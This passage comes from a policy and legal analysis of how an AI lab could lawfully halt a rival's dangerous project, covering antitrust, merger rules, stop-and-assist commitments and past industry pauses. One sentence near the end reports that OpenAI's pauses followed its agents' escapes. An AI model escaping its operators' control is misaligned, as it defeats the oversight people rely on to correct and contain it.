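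**A could join B's project** by stopping its own training and lending B 300 researchers and some of its computers. The directors could approve this too, but they believe B's system is dangerous, so they would have to explain why A's help would make it safer and not just finish it sooner. They could ask for control of the safety tests, and for payment or a share of B's revenue. Delaware courts can block a deal so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would accept it, though A's public purpose would make some generosity easier to defend. If A handed over nearly all its assets, its stockholders would have to vote on the deal. A director with a large investment in B should not take part in the decision.

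OpenAI's board could cite the company's charter, which promises this kind of help to a safer project, and the company's commitment to Delaware to use the charter's principles in carrying out its mission. But antitrust law may still prohibit a deal that the board has the authority to approve.

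## Lawful measures and whether they would stop a rival

The table lists eleven alternatives to sabotage that Company A could pursue alone or with a willing partner, the main conditions under which each is lawful, and what would probably happen if B or C refused to stop.

| Measure | Lawful if | If B refuses | If C refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause A's own training | A decides alone and tells its investors | B carries on and may gain A's customers | C carries on and catches up |
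| Win customers | A does not sell below cost | B needs more money from investors | Little effect, since C earns most of its money in China |
| Hire the rival's staff | They bring no secrets and do real work | B slows down, perhaps badly | Few are likely to move |
| Withhold A's models | A decides alone and does it openly | B uses its own models | C uses its own, or disguised accounts |
| Publish evidence of danger | The facts are true | Nothing, unless officials or investors act | Nothing, unless Chinese officials act |
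| Report the rival to regulators | The report is honest | An official order could bind B | Export controls could slow C |
| Give away safety tools | A attaches no exclusive terms | B can ignore them | C can ignore them |
| Admit outside evaluators | A's contract covers only A | B can keep them out | C can keep them out |
| Join open standards bodies | Rivals get a fair hearing | Nothing, unless a law or customers require the standard | The same |
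| Buy the rival | Its owners sell and merger law allows it | The government would probably sue | US and Chinese rules block the sale |
| Stop and assist the rival | The terms survive antitrust review | A stops and B speeds up | The same, and export law may forbid the help |

Only an official order or a sale by B's owners could halt B against its researchers' wishes. The other measures depend on B changing its mind or running short of something it needs.

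### Customers, staff and access to models

Losing customers would hurt B, but a lab can train models without them. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised money the next year at a valuation of $32 billion without having sold a product. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early models.

Hiring can end a small lab's work. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection AI and most of its roughly 70 employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection stopped competing at the frontier and began selling software to businesses. Britain's competition authority decided it could review the hiring as a merger, then cleared it. A could therefore face merger review even if it hires a rival's staff without buying the company.

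Bigger labs can survive hiring raids. Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025, after offers that Sam Altman said reached $100 million, and OpenAI still released GPT-5 that August. C's researchers would also need American visas. A White House proclamation put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled workers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. The fee for 200 researchers would be $20 million, which is small compared with $1 billion a year in salaries. It would be harder to persuade the researchers to leave China.

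The law on refusals to deal usually allows A to refuse to sell its models to B, but refusing achieves little when another company sells a similar product. Within hours of Anthropic refusing to drop its limits on military use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Refusing would matter more if A's models became much better than B's at AI research, because B would then lose a tool it could not replace.

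### Warnings, evaluators and shared standards

A true warning carries little legal risk, but it stops a rival only if somebody with power over the rival believes it. Published evidence has led officials to act before. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos had found security flaws nearly two decades old, and Axios credits that disclosure with pushing the Trump administration into the role of industry gatekeeper. But a company that publishes alarming results cannot choose which lab the government will restrict. Two months after the disclosure, the administration's export order led Anthropic to shut off its own best models.

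Other companies have copied the admission of evaluators more than any of the other measures, at least on paper. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other big labs endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace within nine hours, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic.

Letting a competitor inspect the models has proved harder. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). They reportedly came close to a further agreement later (The Information, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*), which collapsed after reaching the contract stage (Ehsan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*). B has less reason to open its cluster to A's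 testers than these two companies had to cooperate, because they publicly agree about the danger and B disagrees with A about it.

Rivals adopt each other's tools when the tools help them sell, but a standard that required B to stop training would bring B no customers. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software, and OpenAI and Google had both adopted it within five months. Anthropic has also given away Petri, a program that tests models for bad behaviour, which B could download.

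Amodei thinks competition for staff can spread safety practices in a similar way. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes the idea but suspects some candidates name the practice to seem a good cultural fit. He also considers the standard that the other companies are copying "woefully inadequate". Recruiting pressure probably works best on practices that are easy to copy, and abandoning a training run is about the largest concession A could ask of B.

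### Buying the rival

If A bought B, it could tell B's staff to stop. The government could sue before any harm occurred, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans mergers that may lessen competition. In United States v. Philadelphia National Bank (1963), the Supreme Court blocked a merger that would have given one bank at least 30 percent of its local market. Courts have since presumed that such mergers are illegal unless the companies show otherwise.

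The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the companies' market shares. They presume harm if a merger raises this total by more than 100 points and leaves the buyer with more than 30 percent of the market. When two companies merge, the total rises by twice the product of their shares:

- A buys B: 2 × 60 × 25 = 3,000 points.
- A buys C: 2 × 60 × 1 = 120 points.

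Even buying a company with 1 percent of American sales would exceed the limit. A could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the merger would prevent a disaster, but in the Philadelphia case the Court refused to uphold an anticompetitive merger based on "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits".

A's plan to close B's project would increase its legal risk. In 2013 Questcor, which sold the drug Acthar, bought the American rights to Synacthen, a possible competitor that U.S. regulators had not yet approved. The FTC alleged that Questcor did this to keep Synacthen away from companies that would have developed it. In 2017 Questcor's new owner paid $100 million to settle and agreed to license Synacthen to another company. B's unfinished system would also be a possible competitor that had not reached the market. If A lost such a case after the purchase, a court could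 order it to sell B's project to a buyer that would finish it.

Even if the administration shared A's fears and let the deal through, state attorneys general could still sue, as they did over Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. B might also finish its system before the deal closed. B is months from finishing, while A would have to wait at least 30 days after notifying the government, and an in-depth investigation often takes about a year. A could not order B to stop training during the waiting period, because a buyer that takes control before the period ends breaks the notification law. In January 2025 three oil companies paid a record $5.6 million over a deal in which the buyers had halted the target's new drilling before the waiting period ended. A might think a fine of that size worth paying, but a judge could also order that B's independence be restored.

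The failing-firm defence allows some mergers that would otherwise be illegal, on the theory that the target's assets are about to leave the market anyway. Under the 2023 guidelines, the companies must show three things:

1. The target cannot pay its debts in the near future.
2. It could not reorganize successfully in bankruptcy.
3. It has made a genuine effort to find a buyer that would threaten competition less, and has found none.

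B does not meet the first condition while investors are willing to fund it. If a price war had ruined B, the third condition would defeat A's purpose, because any offer above the liquidation value of B's assets counts as a reasonable alternative. A buyer that wanted to finish B's system would therefore have priority over A, which wanted to shut it down. Courts rarely accept the defence. In 1969 the Supreme Court rejected it for two Tucson newspapers that had combined their businesses, partly because the owners of the weaker one had not tried to sell it to anyone else. Congress passed an exemption for newspapers the next year.

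If A lawfully bought B, B's researchers might still start again elsewhere. California lets the buyer of a business bar the selling owners from competing, so A could restrain B's founders, but probably not most of its engineers. Buying C would itself conflict with a U.S. Treasury rule that, since January 2025, has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models above certain levels of computing power. A frontier lab would be over those levels. Chinese regulators would also have to approve the sale.

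### Stop-and-assist

OpenAI promised in 2018 to give way to a rival in some circumstances, rather than try to halt it. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

It is unclear how far the promise still applies. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained a commitment on the charter's principles in October 2025. The California Attorney General required OpenAI to publish the charter, but changes to it are not among the events that require notice to the state. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's earlier plans, lists stop-and-assist among the commitments that survived.

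Six months later OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not mention stepping aside. In it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026) concludes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The documents do not fully support that conclusion, since Altman did not withdraw the charter and OpenAI had made its commitments to two attorneys general. But a rival would be unwise to rely on a promise that the chief executive left out of the new statement.

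*AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) is the fullest legal analysis of the clause. The paper applies Article 101 of the EU treaty, which covers anticompetitive agreements, and considers making the promise separately from keeping it.

A company that makes the promise alone has no agreement with anyone, so Article 101 does not apply. The risk begins when competitors respond with similar promises. In a container shipping case, the European Commission took the preliminary view that companies could break the law by publicly announcing their future prices, even without direct contact. Hua and Belfield therefore advise companies not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt the clause. This is a problem for A, which wants B to make the promise.

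A company can also keep the promise on its own. It may slow its research, move engineers to safety work or put them on leave, as long as it does not discuss the timing or method with the leader. If it joins the leader's project, the two have a research agreement. EU rules exempt many such agreements, but partners that already compete qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The EU has replaced the regulation that Hua and Belfield studied in 2023 but kept that limit. A and B would far exceed the limit if their European shares resembled their American ones. A project that creates a wholly new market can escape the limit, but not if the partners restrict output or eliminate competition in innovation.

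The companies could then ask for an individual exemption. They would have to prove that cooperation produced a safer system, although competition law normally assumes that a race gives customers better products. They would also have to show that a milder measure, such as outside audits, would not have worked. The last condition is that real competition remain. Hua and Belfield describe this as a catch-22, because keeping more companies in the race makes the arrangement more likely to be lawful but less effective at calming the race.

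They suggest cooperating early, before the weaker company is close to building its own system, and moving its staff to safety research instead of closing the company. The first suggestion fits OpenAI's clause badly, because a project with an even chance of reaching AGI within two years is already at a late stage, when the law is strictest.

American law similarly distinguishes stopping alone from assisting. Under either system, a stop-and-assist promise restrains the company that gives way. A could use it against B only if B had made the promise and accepted that A's project was safer and closer to success, but B's researchers believe neither. If A stepped aside for B, A would end its training and assign its researchers to the project it fears, in return for whatever say over safety B was willing to give.

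### What happened when companies called for pauses or paused

The best-known appeal for a voluntary halt was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company about two weeks earlier. No leading lab announced a pause and no government imposed one. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

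That April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. The letter may have helped make the idea of a pause respectable, but it failed to stop particular companies.

Anthropic instead promised, in a safety policy first published in September 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it narrowed the promise, saying it would delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead," as quoted by Axios. The exception applies when a rival is close behind, which is when A's dispute with B arises. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and blamed them for not turning their voluntary commitments into law earlier.

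Anthropic has nevertheless shown some caution since then by holding Mythos back from general release from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. If he is right, Anthropic's competitors used the time to catch up.

The clearest case of a lab pausing alone is the training delay that Amodei revealed on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment,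 and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research continues, and Amodei said he would extend the pause if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait two weeks before it lets a newly trained, frontier-advancing model help improve the abilities of its successors.

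Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. It concedes that something in the schedule probably moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Sales hardly suffered in the meantime, since Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The rise suggests that investors can tolerate a six-week delay, but it is weak evidence of how they would react to the year-long pause that A's board considered.

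Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. No rival appears to have announced a matching delay by early December. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn followed its agents' escapes, and Anthropic released new models on 28 September and 7 October, shortly after the second pause. Product launches are weak evidence about training, because companies finish a model well before they sell it. Still, no lab seems to have stopped a training run because a competitor had.

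A pause by A could even help B. A might lose $20 billion in American sales over a year, which would raise B's to $45 billion, and B could spend the extra money on the system A fears. But B might be rushing mainly because A is ahead, in which case A's pause would give B room to be careful. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 wrote that labs cutting corners to catch up push everyone to speed up. Which effect is larger depends on B's reasons for racing, and A can only guess at them.

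*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers built their complaint from the labs' public statements, so A also has to be careful how it explains a pause. A should announce the pause as its own decision, give its own reasons and set its own review date. If A adds that it will resume unless B also stops, it gives B a stronger reason to stop but also gives plaintiffs better evidence of an offer to collude.
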